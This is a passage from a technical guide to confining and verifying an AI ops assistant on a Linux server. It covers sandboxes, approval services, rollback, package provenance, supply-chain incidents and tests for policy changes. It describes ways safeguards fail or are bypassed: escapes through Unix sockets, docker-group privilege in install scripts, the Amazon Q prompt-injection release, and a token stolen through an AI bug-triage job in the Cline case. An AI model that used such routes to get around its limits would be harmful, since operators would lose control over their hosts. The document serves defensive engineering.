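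Users may respond to these obstacles by switching the sandbox off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 41 of them, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files inside it. When a command fails in the sandbox, some products offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

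A sandboxed command can also bypass its restrictions through Unix sockets, which programs on one machine use to exchange requests. A read-only view of the disk doesn't block them. For example, an account in the `docker` group keeps its root-level access if a sandboxed command can reach Docker's socket. The sandbox on web-3 should hide all sockets that the diagnosis doesn't need.

### Making changes from outside the sandbox

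The best design for web-3 is probably to run diagnostic commands in a sandbox with no write access, no network and no sudo, and to make changes through a separate service outside it. The service accepts only a few requests, such as restarting nginx or deleting one old log, and the assistant's main program sends them after approval. The sandboxed commands can't reach the service, so a diagnostic script can't skip the approval.

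*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a similar service for cloud systems, which sorts repairs by how it can recover from them. It can repeat some actions safely and reverse others automatically. Some need a compensating step, such as sending traffic back to a drained server. The service blocks irreversible actions until an operator authorises them through a separate channel.

The change still needs limits of its own, and systemd can set them. This unit runs the root-owned log helper from the sudo rules on one file:

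```ini
# delete-nginx-log@.service
[Service]
Type=oneshot
ExecStart=/usr/local/libexec/delete-nginx-log %i
ProtectSystem=strict
ReadWritePaths=/var/log/nginx
PrivateNetwork=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=
NoNewPrivileges=yes
```

`ProtectSystem=strict` makes nearly the whole file system read-only, and `ReadWritePaths` makes the log directory writable again. The empty capability list removes root's power to ignore file permissions, but the job can still delete logs because root owns the directory. `NoNewPrivileges` doesn't interfere with the job, which systemd starts as root and which never needs sudo. These settings suit a fixed program but not scripts from the model, because a process running as root might use a socket to have systemd do something outside the limits.

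The third option is a disposable copy of web-3 in a virtual machine, where the assistant can try anything to diagnose the fault. Somebody still has to apply the repair to the real server. An administrator should remove web-3's passwords and keys from the copy and disconnect it from the network so that it can't send real mail or write to the real database. The copy may not reproduce a fault that depends on live traffic or a shared disk.

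### Holding changes until someone accepts them

Sandboxes limit where a wrong command can do damage, but the log directory has to be writable during the clean-up, so the files in it need another safeguard. The simplest is a preview. For example, `logrotate --debug` shows what log rotation would do without changing the logs. `rm` has no such option, so the change service has to list the files and their sizes itself.

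An overlay file system lets a command run while keeping its changes separate. It puts a writable layer over a read-only view of the disk. Changed files go into the writable layer, and a deletion leaves a marker there that hides the original file. The user can then apply the changes or discard them. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that does this without root. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes another that switches layers to return to any checkpoint in the same amount of time, regardless of the checkpoint's age.

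Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. They tested it on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command also did damage, such as a formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one project, by asking the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, but the user could still decide whether to keep them.

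On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

I trust the eight corrections more than the claim that YoloFS prevented harm in all 11 cases. In the remaining three, users had to notice the damage at the final review, and the researchers didn't test whether they would. Those changes looked like part of the job. For example, an installer replaced the configuration with defaults. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

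Deleting a log through an overlay on web-3 frees no space, because the overlay only hides the file in its upper layer and the original stays on the disk. Nginx runs outside the overlay, so it wouldn't see the changes either. Overlays suit edits to configuration files better than clean-ups.

### Snapshots and later work

A snapshot records the state of a file system at one moment. On Btrfs and ZFS, it keeps the data of files deleted afterwards, so deleting logs after taking a snapshot frees little or no space. An LVM snapshot, which works on the disk volume below the file system, lets the file system reuse the space but needs spare space elsewhere for the old data.

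Restoring a snapshot can also destroy work done since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file in *Can You Undo It?*. Restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later edit. Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit avoided that loss but left the agent's edit in place. A merge kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

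If someone rolls back all of `/var` on web-3 to recover one log, the server loses everything written there since the snapshot, possibly including database records. It is safer to copy only the missing log out of the snapshot. Even that can cause trouble if later commands relied on the change being undone, as *NaSh* (2025) points out in its design for a shell with undo.

Rewinding the conversation does not undo changes on the server. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that a complete rollback must also clean up the assistant's memory. Otherwise, the assistant may continue as if a deletion were still in effect after it has been undone.

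### Delayed deletion and separate backups

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through its API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Its dashboard already allowed this recovery, but the API, which programs and agents use, did not. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups, according to Abdelwahab.

The delay would probably have been long enough for PocketOS, whose customers were missing their bookings the next day. It wouldn't help with data that nobody looks at for a week. The credential that requests a deletion must also be unable to shorten the delay, and a tester should check this.

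On web-3, the equivalent is to move old logs to a holding directory on another disk or server and delete them two days later. Moving them within the same disk would leave it full.

Backups need the same separation. A backup server can log in to web-3 and fetch the data with its own key, so web-3 holds no credential for the backups. This conflicts slightly with quick recovery. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly reversible only if whoever took it can also restore the old state without another person's help. The assistant could have read-only access to recent backups, but backups often contain data that a repair doesn't need. For most servers, I think it is better for an administrator to restore the data.

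### Repairs that stop halfway

If the connection to web-3 drops during a command, the assistant may not know whether the command ran. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem by running simulated business tasks twice, once normally and once with the confirmation lost after a change had gone through.

The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they succeeded in only 46.72% of runs where a confirmation was lost. Simply retrying duplicated the change in 53.33% of trials. The agents ran on two small Llama models, but the researchers found a similar gap with newer commercial models.

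One remedy is to attach an identifier to each request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Only three of the 12 simulated services supported this. On those three, the agents recovered every time without duplicates, but across all 12 the duplicate rate was 45.42%. The service that makes the change therefore has to support the identifiers itself.

Some commands are safe to repeat. Repeating a request to delete `access.log-20260801.gz` has no effect, but repeating a request to delete "the oldest log" removes another file. The change service on web-3 should accept only exact names and record the request numbers it has handled.

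A repair can also finish and leave the system worse off. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a group of cloud-repair agents built around a rule called Transactional No-Regression, under which the system undoes repair attempts that make matters worse. On two benchmarks, the agents solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents. This supports letting agents try a repair and back out of it, though the figure measures successful repairs, not how reliably the undo worked.

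Designs that support rollback are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works.

### Using reversibility to decide when to ask

An assistant could ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a score for this:

```text
confidence = 1 - (B / Bmax) × (1 - r)
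```

B is the estimated extent of the damage, Bmax is the largest such estimate among the repairs under consideration, and r is how easily someone can reverse the action, from 0 to 1. The values of r come from 30 hand-labelled past recoveries. Restoring an old configuration gets 0.90 and a restart gets 0.10. By default, if confidence is at least 0.6, the system runs an action without asking.

The formula has a serious weakness because it can let an irreversible action run without approval. An action with r = 0 and only 30% of the largest estimated damage gets a confidence of 0.70, which is enough for it to run. Because Bmax depends on the alternatives, adding a worse option to the list can also raise a dangerous action's confidence enough for it to run without approval. An assistant for web-3 should always ask before taking an irreversible action.

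Waghmare and Sufi use five fixed classes instead, and treat any unknown tool as irreversible. Their labels are uncertain too. When one of them reviewed 148 labels with AI help, only 75 matched the original list, and most of the others came out less reversible. Their tests also contradicted their classification of a git commit as reversible, because the documented way to undo it didn't fully restore an unfinished merge.

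### Effects nobody can undo

*Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from effects that other people or systems can see. A message or an API call must wait for approval because, once it is sent, the sender can only try to compensate for its effects. The assistant on web-3 could hold a customer notification until an administrator has read it.

Disclosure is the clearest example of an action that can't be reversed. If a command prints a database password and the output reaches an outside provider, deleting the conversation doesn't make the password secret again. The administrator has to replace the password and check whether anyone used it. Because backups can't undo a disclosure, YoloFS asks before a command reads files in the user's home directory but lets it change project files without asking.

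Undoing a command also can't recover lost time or failed requests. Restarting a healthy nginx may disconnect visitors, and bringing it back up doesn't complete their orders. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging reversibility by an action's consequences, and requiring more evidence and independent review when repair is impossible.

### Deleting the logs on web-3

Suppose the assistant has found 12 old compressed logs that take up 31 GB. The clean-up could run like this:

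| Step | Where it runs | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Find the large files | Sandbox with no write access or network | None for any private data in the output |
| Show the names and sizes for approval | Change service | None needed |
| Copy the files to the log server and compare hashes | A job that can connect only to that server | An administrator removes the copies |
| Delete the 12 files | The confined systemd job, once per file | Copy them back from the log server |
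| Restart nginx | Change service | None for connections it interrupts |

The copying needs almost no free space on web-3, so it works even when the disk is full. The assistant's accounts can add files to the log server but not delete them. The copies should expire after a set period because they contain customers' addresses.

If the log server is unreachable or a hash differs, the change service stops before deleting anything. After the deletion, it checks the free space with `df` instead of only confirming that the files are gone. Linux keeps a deleted file's data until every process that has it open closes it, so a deleted log can still fill the disk.

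## Verifying the built package

The helper, the sudo rules and the policy file can all be correct in the assistant's source code and still not protect web-3, because web-3 uses the files that a package installed there. A package is an archive of files with instructions for installing them, and it can differ from the source in ways that a code review won't reveal.

A common fault in a built package is a missing file. Many Python builds include program files automatically but add a data file such as `policy.yaml` only if the packaging settings list it. The developers' tests still pass because they run in the source directory, where the file exists. Permissions can be wrong too. Git records whether a file is executable but not who owns it or who may write to it, so those details come from the packaging instructions and the build machine. Someone may also have added code during or after the build.

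### Building the package and listing its contents

Suppose a company packages its assistant as `ops-assistant` 3.2 for web-3, which runs RHEL. The build should start from the tagged commit that the reviewers approved, in a clean environment with only the tools the package declares. It should not run on a developer's laptop, which may hold an edited policy file that never reached the repository. The build record should contain the commit's full hash, since anyone with enough access can move a tag to another commit. A separate step should fetch the dependencies and check their hashes, so the build can run without a network connection.

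RPM is RHEL's package format, and a wheel is Python's format for ready-built packages.

| Step | Debian | RPM | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in a clean environment | `sbuild` | `mock` | `python -m build` in a new container |
| List the files | `dpkg-deb --contents` | `rpm -qplv` | `python -m zipfile -l` for a wheel |
| Show installation scripts | `dpkg-deb --control` | `rpm -qp --scripts`, then `--triggers` | A wheel has none |
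| Look for common faults | `lintian` | `rpmlint` | `check-wheel-contents` |
| Test the installed package | `piuparts`, `autopkgtest` | `tmt` on a new virtual machine | The project's tests in a new virtual environment |
| Compare two packages | `diffoscope` | `diffoscope` | `diffoscope` |

For `ops-assistant` 3.2, the file list might include these lines, without sizes and dates:

```text
-rwxr-xr-x  root  root              /usr/bin/ops-assistant
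-rwxr-xr-x  root  root              /usr/libexec/delete-nginx-log
-r--r-----  root  root              /etc/sudoers.d/ops-assistant
drwxrwxr-x  root  assistant-repair  /etc/ops-assistant
-rw-r--r--  root  root              /etc/ops-assistant/policy.yaml
```

This package has two faults. First, only root can write to `policy.yaml`, but the group `assistant-repair` can write to the directory that contains it, so the assistant's repair account could delete the policy and replace it. Second, someone moved the helper out of `/usr/local`, which packagers normally leave to the administrator, but didn't update the sudo rule, which still names `/usr/local/libexec/delete-nginx-log`. Sudo will refuse to run the helper from its new location. That is harmless in itself, but it may tempt an administrator to widen the rule.

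An `s` among the permission letters marks a setuid program or its group equivalent, setgid. The assistant shouldn't need either. This list doesn't show Linux capabilities. For an RPM package, `rpm -qp --filecaps` prints them, while Debian packages usually set them in an installation script.

`lintian` and `rpmlint` find faults common to many packages, but neither can determine which files this package should contain. The company therefore needs its own list of expected files, owners and permissions, and the build should stop if the package differs from it. A reviewer should also extract the policy and compare it with the copy in the approved commit, because a test policy that allows everything can have the same name and permissions as the approved one. `visudo` can check the syntax of the extracted sudoers file.

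### Scripts that run as root during installation

An RPM or Debian package can contain scripts that the package manager runs as root before or after it copies the files. Suppose `ops-assistant` has this one:

```text
after installation:
    useradd --system assistant-repair
    usermod --append --groups docker assistant-repair
    systemctl enable --now ops-assistant.service
```

The second command gives the repair account root-level power through the `docker` group, which neither the file list nor the sudo rules would show. The third starts the assistant before the administrator can review the policy. RPM packages can also contain triggers, scripts that run when someone installs or removes a different package, perhaps months later.

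A Python wheel has no installation scripts and can't set a file's owner or setuid bit. It also can't put a sudoers file in `/etc`, so that file has to come from another package or the administrator. However, if `pip`, Python's package installer, gets a source archive instead of a wheel, it runs the package's build code, as root if root started `pip`. The option `--only-binary :all:` prevents this. A reviewer should also look for `.pth` files in the wheel, because they can run code every time Python starts.

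### Tests on a disposable host

The next step is to install the package on a disposable machine. The machine should hold no real keys or data, because the installation tests run the package's scripts as root. Debian, for example, runs the `piuparts` installation test through sudo with an 80-minute limit.

After installation, `rpm -V` compares each file's contents, owner and permissions with what the package declared, so it can't detect permissions that the packager declared wrongly. Debian's `dpkg --verify` compares only the contents. On either system, `namei -l` followed by the policy's path prints the owner and permissions of the file and every directory above it.

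The tester then sends commands straight to the policy layer, without a model:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Submit `df` | It runs |
| Submit a harmless command that no rule allows | The policy layer refuses and logs it |
| Rename the policy file, then submit `df` | Refused |
| Replace the policy with an empty file | Refused |
| Add a syntax error to the policy | Refused |
| Make the policy unreadable to the checker | Refused |
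| Let the assistant's account own the policy | The assistant does not start |
| Disconnect the reviewing model | Every command that needs its verdict is refused |

The first row matters because a broken assistant would pass most of the other tests. The empty file needs particular care because many parsers accept it as valid and return a policy with no rules. The tester should also repeat each policy test after restarting the assistant, because a running program may still have the old policy in memory.

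Upgrades and removals can leave the wrong sudo rules in force. If an administrator has edited a configuration file that the packager marked to be kept, RPM preserves the edited version and saves the new one with the ending `.rpmnew`. Sudo skips the new file because its name contains a dot, so a narrower rule in version 3.2 would have no effect on that host. On Debian, removing a package normally leaves its configuration files, including its sudo rules, in place until someone purges the package.

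A rebuild needs the same tests even if the source hasn't changed, because newer compilers and libraries can change the built package. Debian began running its automatic package tests on such rebuilds in 2026, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026).

### Checksums and signatures

These tests apply only to the file that the tester installed, so web-3 has to receive the same one. Comparing the hashes of the two files is an easy way to confirm this. RHEL Lightspeed publishes its *Linux MCP Server* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where the page for version 1.4.1 lists a SHA-256 hash for the wheel and another for the source archive. With `--require-hashes`, `pip` refuses any file whose hash differs from the one the administrator recorded.

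A matching checksum proves only that two files are identical. An attacker who can replace a release on a download page can usually replace the hash beside it, so the recorded hash has to come from the package that passed the tests. The page also lists MD5 hashes, which no longer protect against deliberate forgery. The two archives differ in size by a factor of almost 88, so someone who has read the source archive still has to open the wheel to see what it installs.

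A signature proves that the holder of a private key signed this exact file. RPM packages normally carry their own signatures. Debian instead signs the repository's index, which lists the hash of every package. `dpkg` therefore doesn't check a signature when someone installs a Debian package they downloaded by hand. By default, RHEL's `dnf` also skips the signature check when an administrator specifies a package file by its path.

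A build system signs whatever it builds, so a bad build also gets a valid signature. The signature doesn't show that anyone inspected the package or that the key's owner was honest.

### Provenance

Provenance is a signed record of which source and which build process produced a package. Many projects sign it through Sigstore, a public signing service, so they don't have to store a permanent key. The build platform gives the build job a short-lived identity token, which the job presents to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate naming the workflow file that defines the build. The job then signs the record, and a public log stores an entry that anyone can look up.

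For `linux-mcp-server` 1.4.1, these records (called attestations) name the repository, the workflow `build-publish.yml`, the tag and the full commit hash. An administrator can compare that hash with the commit the reviewers approved. The attestations use PyPI's "publish" type, which identifies the workflow that uploaded the file but doesn't list everything that went into the build. Because `pip` has traditionally checked only hashes, verifying attestations requires a separate tool such as `pypi-attestations`.

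SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, grades how much a provenance record is worth. Its current version is 1.2, and SLSA's *Build* defines these levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The package has provenance, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a commit outside the official repository |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
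| 3 | Builds cannot influence each other or reach the signing secrets | Tampering during the build |

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance on npm, the JavaScript package registry. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers' code reached the release build through a shared cache and stole the job's identity token. The provenance records correctly named TanStack's own repository, workflow and build machine, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

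Some reports described these packages as level 3. SLSA disputes this because the platform didn't isolate its builds from each other. It puts npm's built-in provenance at level 2 and argues that a level 3 platform would have blocked the attack. The specification's supporters have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the requirements do forbid both the shared cache and the exposed token. The simplest warning sign, unrelated to provenance, was that both build runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. An alert for failed runs that publish packages could have shortened the exposure by hours.

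Red Hat suffered a related attack on 1 June. Unit 42, a security research team, counted at least 32 malicious npm packages with valid provenance. An attacker used an employee's compromised GitHub account to push commits that bypassed code review, and the real pipeline built them. These were orphan commits, which have no link to the project's earlier history. A rule requiring packages to be built from a reviewed branch would probably have rejected them. SLSA's newer source track supports such rules by recording how each commit entered the repository.

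The malicious code ran from a script before installation, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026). The packages were parts of a web interface and were unrelated to the MCP server. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says the company strips installation-time scripts from packages before deploying them to that interface.

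### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If an independent party gets the same file, an attacker who compromised only the original build machine cannot have altered the package. A poisoned cache like TanStack's would make the two files differ.

In May 2026, Debian began blocking unreproducible new packages from its testing release, along with updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that more than 98% of the packages in that release already passed the reproducibility check. Debian (2026) accepts that there will be exceptions, and its automatic comparison currently excludes separate debugging-data packages. The `rebuilderd` server does the rebuilding. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) wrote it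 to monitor distributions' official packages.

Old releases are harder to check. A study in Reproducible Builds (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid catalogue had once confirmed as reproducible. The researchers could rebuild 83% of the versions, and 94% of those were still identical, or about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. A company that wants to investigate `ops-assistant` 3.2 two years from now should therefore archive the build tools and dependencies with the package.

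Reproducibility can also reveal accidental mistakes. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that a loss of reproducibility had exposed a problem with policies for AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what programs may do. But if the source code is malicious, an independent rebuild produces the same malicious package.

### The xz backdoor

Xz is a set of compression tools. Many Linux systems loaded its library, liblzma, into their SSH server. In March 2024, Freund reported a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that an attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of the previous 0.3.

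Most of the malicious code in the xz backdoor was in the git repository, disguised as compressed test files. The code that activated it was only in the release archives, which distributions downloaded to build their packages. Larhzu (2024), xz's long-time maintainer, writes in *XZ backdoor* that the test files are harmless without the activating code. A second maintainer, known as Jia Tan, had created and signed the archives, so their signatures were valid. Independent rebuilds from the same archive would also have matched the distributed packages.

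Comparing the release archive with the tagged commit would have exposed the extra code, though not easily. Such archives legitimately contain generated files that the repository lacks, and the trigger was in a file that looked like one of them. Building from the commit and regenerating those files is safer, because it would have left the trigger out. Freund found that the backdoor activated only when the build looked like that of a Debian or RPM package, so a test build might have missed it. The test therefore has to use the real packaging tools.

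### The Amazon Q Developer release

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its programming assistant for Visual Studio Code that contained malicious code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had too many permissions. An attacker used the token to commit the code to the repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it.

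The attacker got the repository token from a build. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that its build service could run code from an outsider's proposed change, and that this code could extract the token from memory.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* (2025) traces the attack through public records. On 13 July, the attacker changed the packaging script so that it downloaded a replacement for one of the extension's source files. The replacement was meant to start Amazon's command-line assistant with a malicious prompt and have it run without asking for confirmation. The script made the swap only in production builds, so ordinary test builds contained the original file. Amazon released the extension on 17 July, reversed the change the next day and published a clean version on 19 July.

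A syntax error kept the injected code from doing any damage. The code ran when the extension started but failed to call the command-line assistant, according to Intruder's copy of the vulnerability record, which is slightly more precise on this point than Amazon's bulletin.

The package would have passed a provenance check because Amazon's own pipeline built it from Amazon's repository. A production build without network access would have kept the change out of the package, since the build would have either failed or used the original file. Anyone who reviewed the changes to the packaging script since version 1.83.0 should also have caught it. Amazon also published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, which administrators can use to find remaining copies.

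### The Cline release

Cline is another programming assistant. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm. Rizwan (2026) writes in *Post-mortem* that the program file was identical to the one in version 2.2.3 and that only `package.json`, which describes the package, had changed. It had a new version number and a script that ran after installation to add OpenClaw, a separate open-source project. Cline withdrew the release about eight hours later.

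Reading the installation scripts would have caught the unapproved one in a minute, because it was a single line. Checking only the program's hash would have missed it. A file-by-file comparison with the repository would have revealed it, because no approved commit contained the script. Cline later made that comparison for every npm release since December. Provenance attestations would have been little help, because Cline adopted them only after the incident, but a later version without one would now be suspicious.

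The theft began with Claude, which Cline used to sort incoming bug reports and allowed to run shell commands. Anyone could write a bug report. The sorting job had few rights, but it shared a cache with the job that published releases. A researcher reported the danger on 1 January, and Cline acted only when he made it public on 9 February. Cline then deleted the wrong token while replacing its tokens and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, its staff had checked a management page that listed no active tokens. Cline now tests whether an old token still works.

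### Packages that the assistant installs

If nginx on web-3 fails because a module is missing, the assistant has to install a package, and the package's scripts will run as root. Red Hat's rule that software may come only from configured repositories blocks unknown sources, but the assistant could still install the wrong package from a configured repository.

The assistant can prepare the installation without root. A request for one module may also upgrade nginx or remove another package, so the assistant can first run `dnf install --assumeno` or `apt-get --simulate install`, which print the planned changes without making them. `dnf download` and `apt-get download` fetch the files without installing them. A sandboxed job can then check the signatures and list privileged files and scripts, and the administrator can approve the exact versions and hashes. A root-owned helper should install only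 the approved files, since the repository may offer a newer version by then.

Fully checking every package would be slow. For a package from the distribution's signed repository, most administrators can reasonably accept the signature and the list of changes. For a package from PyPI, npm or a vendor's website, they should also read the scripts and try the installation on a copy of web-3. npm packages often work without their install scripts, which `--ignore-scripts` turns off, but many RPM packages need theirs to create accounts or register services.

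### Packages that the assistant builds

An assistant may also write a package, for example to distribute a corrected nginx configuration to several servers. The model then writes the files, installation scripts and build instructions, so building the package is as risky as running any other script from the model. Even parsing an RPM spec file, which contains the build instructions, can run commands embedded in it.

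The build should run on a disposable machine without a network connection. AWS warns that code run during a build can access anything the build environment can, so the machine should hold no signing key, publishing token or cache that another build uses. A person should write the list of expected files and permissions. If the model wrote it, the list could include an unwanted setuid program.

A separate service should sign the package only if its hash matches that of the package that passed these checks. The assistant should have no access to the signing key. An account that can sign packages and have web-3 install them can run any code there as root, however narrow its sudo rules are.

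## Review checks when the assistant changes

A package that passed every test on Monday may not match what runs on web-3 by Friday. Someone may have added a policy rule, the provider may have replaced the model, and a system update may have installed a new shell. Repeating every test after every change would be safe but so slow that people would skip tests. An assurance case helps because it shows which test results a change makes out of date.

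### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system has a certain property. It starts with a claim, breaks it down into supporting claims, and lists the evidence for each one. The method comes from safety engineering. Railways and nuclear plants use it to argue that their systems are safe to operate. For web-3, the main claim might be "the assistant cannot change the host without a person's approval".

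| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every command passes through the policy layer | Failed attempts to log in to web-3 by another route; audit records that match the assistant's log |
| The checker finds every command in a script | Generated scripts that compare the checker with web-3's shell |
| The rules require approval for every command that changes the host | A corpus of test commands; a comparison with the previous policy |
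| Only the approved command runs | Refusals after a tester alters the script or the host name following approval |
| A command wrongly labelled read-only cannot write | Failed writes from the diagnostic account and its sandbox |
| The assistant cannot change any of these parts | Owners and permissions of the installed files; the full list of its sudo rights |

The case should also state its assumptions, for example that the kernel enforces permissions correctly and that the administrators are honest. The main claim doesn't imply that an approved change is a good one or that private data stays on the server. Those claims would need separate cases.

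Writing the table can expose a weak claim. In Red Hat's design, a model classifies scripts as read-only or not, and it will sometimes be wrong. The company then has to replace the claim that the assistant "cannot" make changes with a measured miss rate, or rely on an account that has no write access.

None of the evidence in the table concerns the model that proposes the commands, so if the case is sound, the company can switch models without weakening the main claim. If a new model version would undermine the claim, one of the limits probably exists only in the prompt.

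Each piece of evidence should list the versions of the policy, parser, shell and package that the tester used. When one of them changes, the evidence is out of date until someone repeats the test.

### Which change needs which check

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | Which commands need approval | The whole corpus; a list of commands whose verdict differs |
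| Sudoers or polkit rule | What the account can do if the policy layer fails | Requests that must fail; the account's full list of rights |
| Tool description | Which tool the model chooses | Past tasks on a test host, counting uses of broad tools |
| System prompt | Which commands the model proposes | The same tasks; a forbidden command sent straight to the policy layer |
| Model version | The same, and the reviewing model's error rates | The same tasks; a test of the reviewing model on the new model's commands |
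| Reviewing model, its instructions or its inputs | Its miss rate and its false alarms | New dangerous and harmless cases, judged by the old and new versions |
| Command parser, or a host's shell | Whether the checker finds every command | Generated scripts; the whole corpus |
| Sandbox or kernel | What a sandboxed command can reach | Attempts to write, connect and use sockets from inside |
| Packaging | Whether the host runs the reviewed files | The package tests, on a disposable host |

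One update can affect several rows. Red Hat's server has the gatekeeper's policy in its program code, so a new version may change the policy, the tool descriptions and the parser together. RHEL Lightspeed plans to let administrators customise the policy, which would make policy changes visible as separate edits.

Users can change the policy without thinking of it as a change. In Claude Code, clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command adds a permanent rule in the middle of a task, without any of the checks above. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either done this or run it in the mode that skips permission prompts. On web-3, the "don't ask again" button should either be missing or only send a proposal to the people who maintain the policy.

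### Commands with a known verdict

The simplest check is a corpus, which here means a file of commands with the verdict that each must receive. For web-3, it might include these entries:

```text
df -h /var/log                               allow
nginx -t && systemctl restart nginx          ask
rm /var/log/nginx/access.log-20260801.gz     ask
rm $(find /var/log/nginx -name '*.gz')       deny
systemctl stop sshd                          deny
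```

The test corpus needs many commands that the checker must allow, as well as dangerous ones. It should also cover every wrapper, redirection and form of quoting that the checker is supposed to handle. A checker written as ordinary code gives the same verdict each time it sees the same command, so a single wrong verdict should stop the release.

Real incidents are a good source of new entries for the corpus. If the assistant once stopped the wrong service on web-3, that command belongs there permanently. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other federal agencies published advice on incidents with AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the advice recommends confirming that strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

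A person who changes a rule can also make a failing test pass by changing the expected verdict. Changes to the test corpus therefore need the same approval as changes to the rules. Even a carefully maintained corpus contains only commands that somebody thought of.

### Comparing the old and new policy

Comparing two versions of a policy finds changes that nobody thought to test. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a tool that lists the requests whose outcomes differ between the two versions. It reads policies in XACML, a standard language whose rules refer to attributes such as a person's role, the action and the resource.

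Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the attributes. Each path through the graph ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". The tool can compare two diagrams to find every combination of attributes for which the policies give different results, without trying the combinations one by one.

The paper's example is a university's policy on grades. Professors may assign internal and external grades, while students may only receive external ones. The university then adds teaching assistants, and a careless author gives them the same rights as professors. The comparison lists eight kinds of request that only the new policy permits, and four of them involve external grades. An administrator who knows that teaching assistants should have nothing to do with external grades can see the mistake, even if nobody wrote that requirement down.

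The main advantage of the comparison over a corpus is that it doesn't need an expected verdict for every entry, but it still depends on an attentive reader. Fisler and colleagues expected a vigilant user to notice the external grades, but this part of their paper only describes what the tool printed and doesn't report a test with real administrators.

*The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, later documentation by Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, describes a command for comparing policies. AWS's `CheckNoNewAccess` reports whether an edited cloud policy permits anything the old one didn't. Progent's solver makes a similar comparison whenever a model proposes a policy update. None of these tools reads rules for shell commands directly, so a company would have to translate its rules into attributes first.

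### One added directory

Suppose the policy for web-3 contains these lines:

```text
DISK_DIRS = ["/var/log/nginx"]

allow  find  in DISK_DIRS, with the listed options only
ask    rm    on named .gz files in DISK_DIRS, without options
```

Last month, old database backups filled the disk, and the assistant could not find them because it was not allowed to search `/srv/backups`. An administrator adds that directory to the `DISK_DIRS` list and describes the change as "let the assistant look for large files in the backup directory". The changed line does not mention deletion.

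To compare the versions, ordinary code can describe each command by four attributes: the program (`find` or `rm`), the directory (nginx logs, backups or elsewhere), whether it uses only permitted options, and whether it is limited to `.gz` files. There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and the verdict changes between versions for three of them.

| Command | Old verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
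| `find` in `/srv/backups`, permitted options, `.gz` files only | Deny | Allow |
| `find` in `/srv/backups`, permitted options, any files | Deny | Allow |
| `rm` on `.gz` files in `/srv/backups`, without options | Deny | Ask |

The administrator wanted the first two changes but not the third. The old policy refused to delete backups, whereas the new one leaves the decision to a person, which risks approval fatigue. The fix is to use separate lists of directories for searching and deletion. A second comparison should then show only the first two rows.

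If only root can write to the backup directory, the sudo rules for web-3 would still stop the deletion, because the repair account's helper deletes only nginx logs. No backup would be lost, but one limit would remain instead of two, so a later mistake in the sudo rules could expose the backups to deletion.

The company can also run both policies on the commands in its logs, including those the old policy refused, to see how often a change would matter in practice. This can't replace comparing the rules, because it would miss the case in the third row if the model had never proposed deleting a backup.

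### Testing the parser against the real shell

Margrave's university example also shows how a comparison can mislead. The first version of the grade policy seemed to stop students from assigning external grades. But XACML allows a request to contain several actions, so a student could ask to both receive and assign a grade in the same request. Fisler and colleagues dealt with this by restricting Margrave's analysis to requests with a single action.

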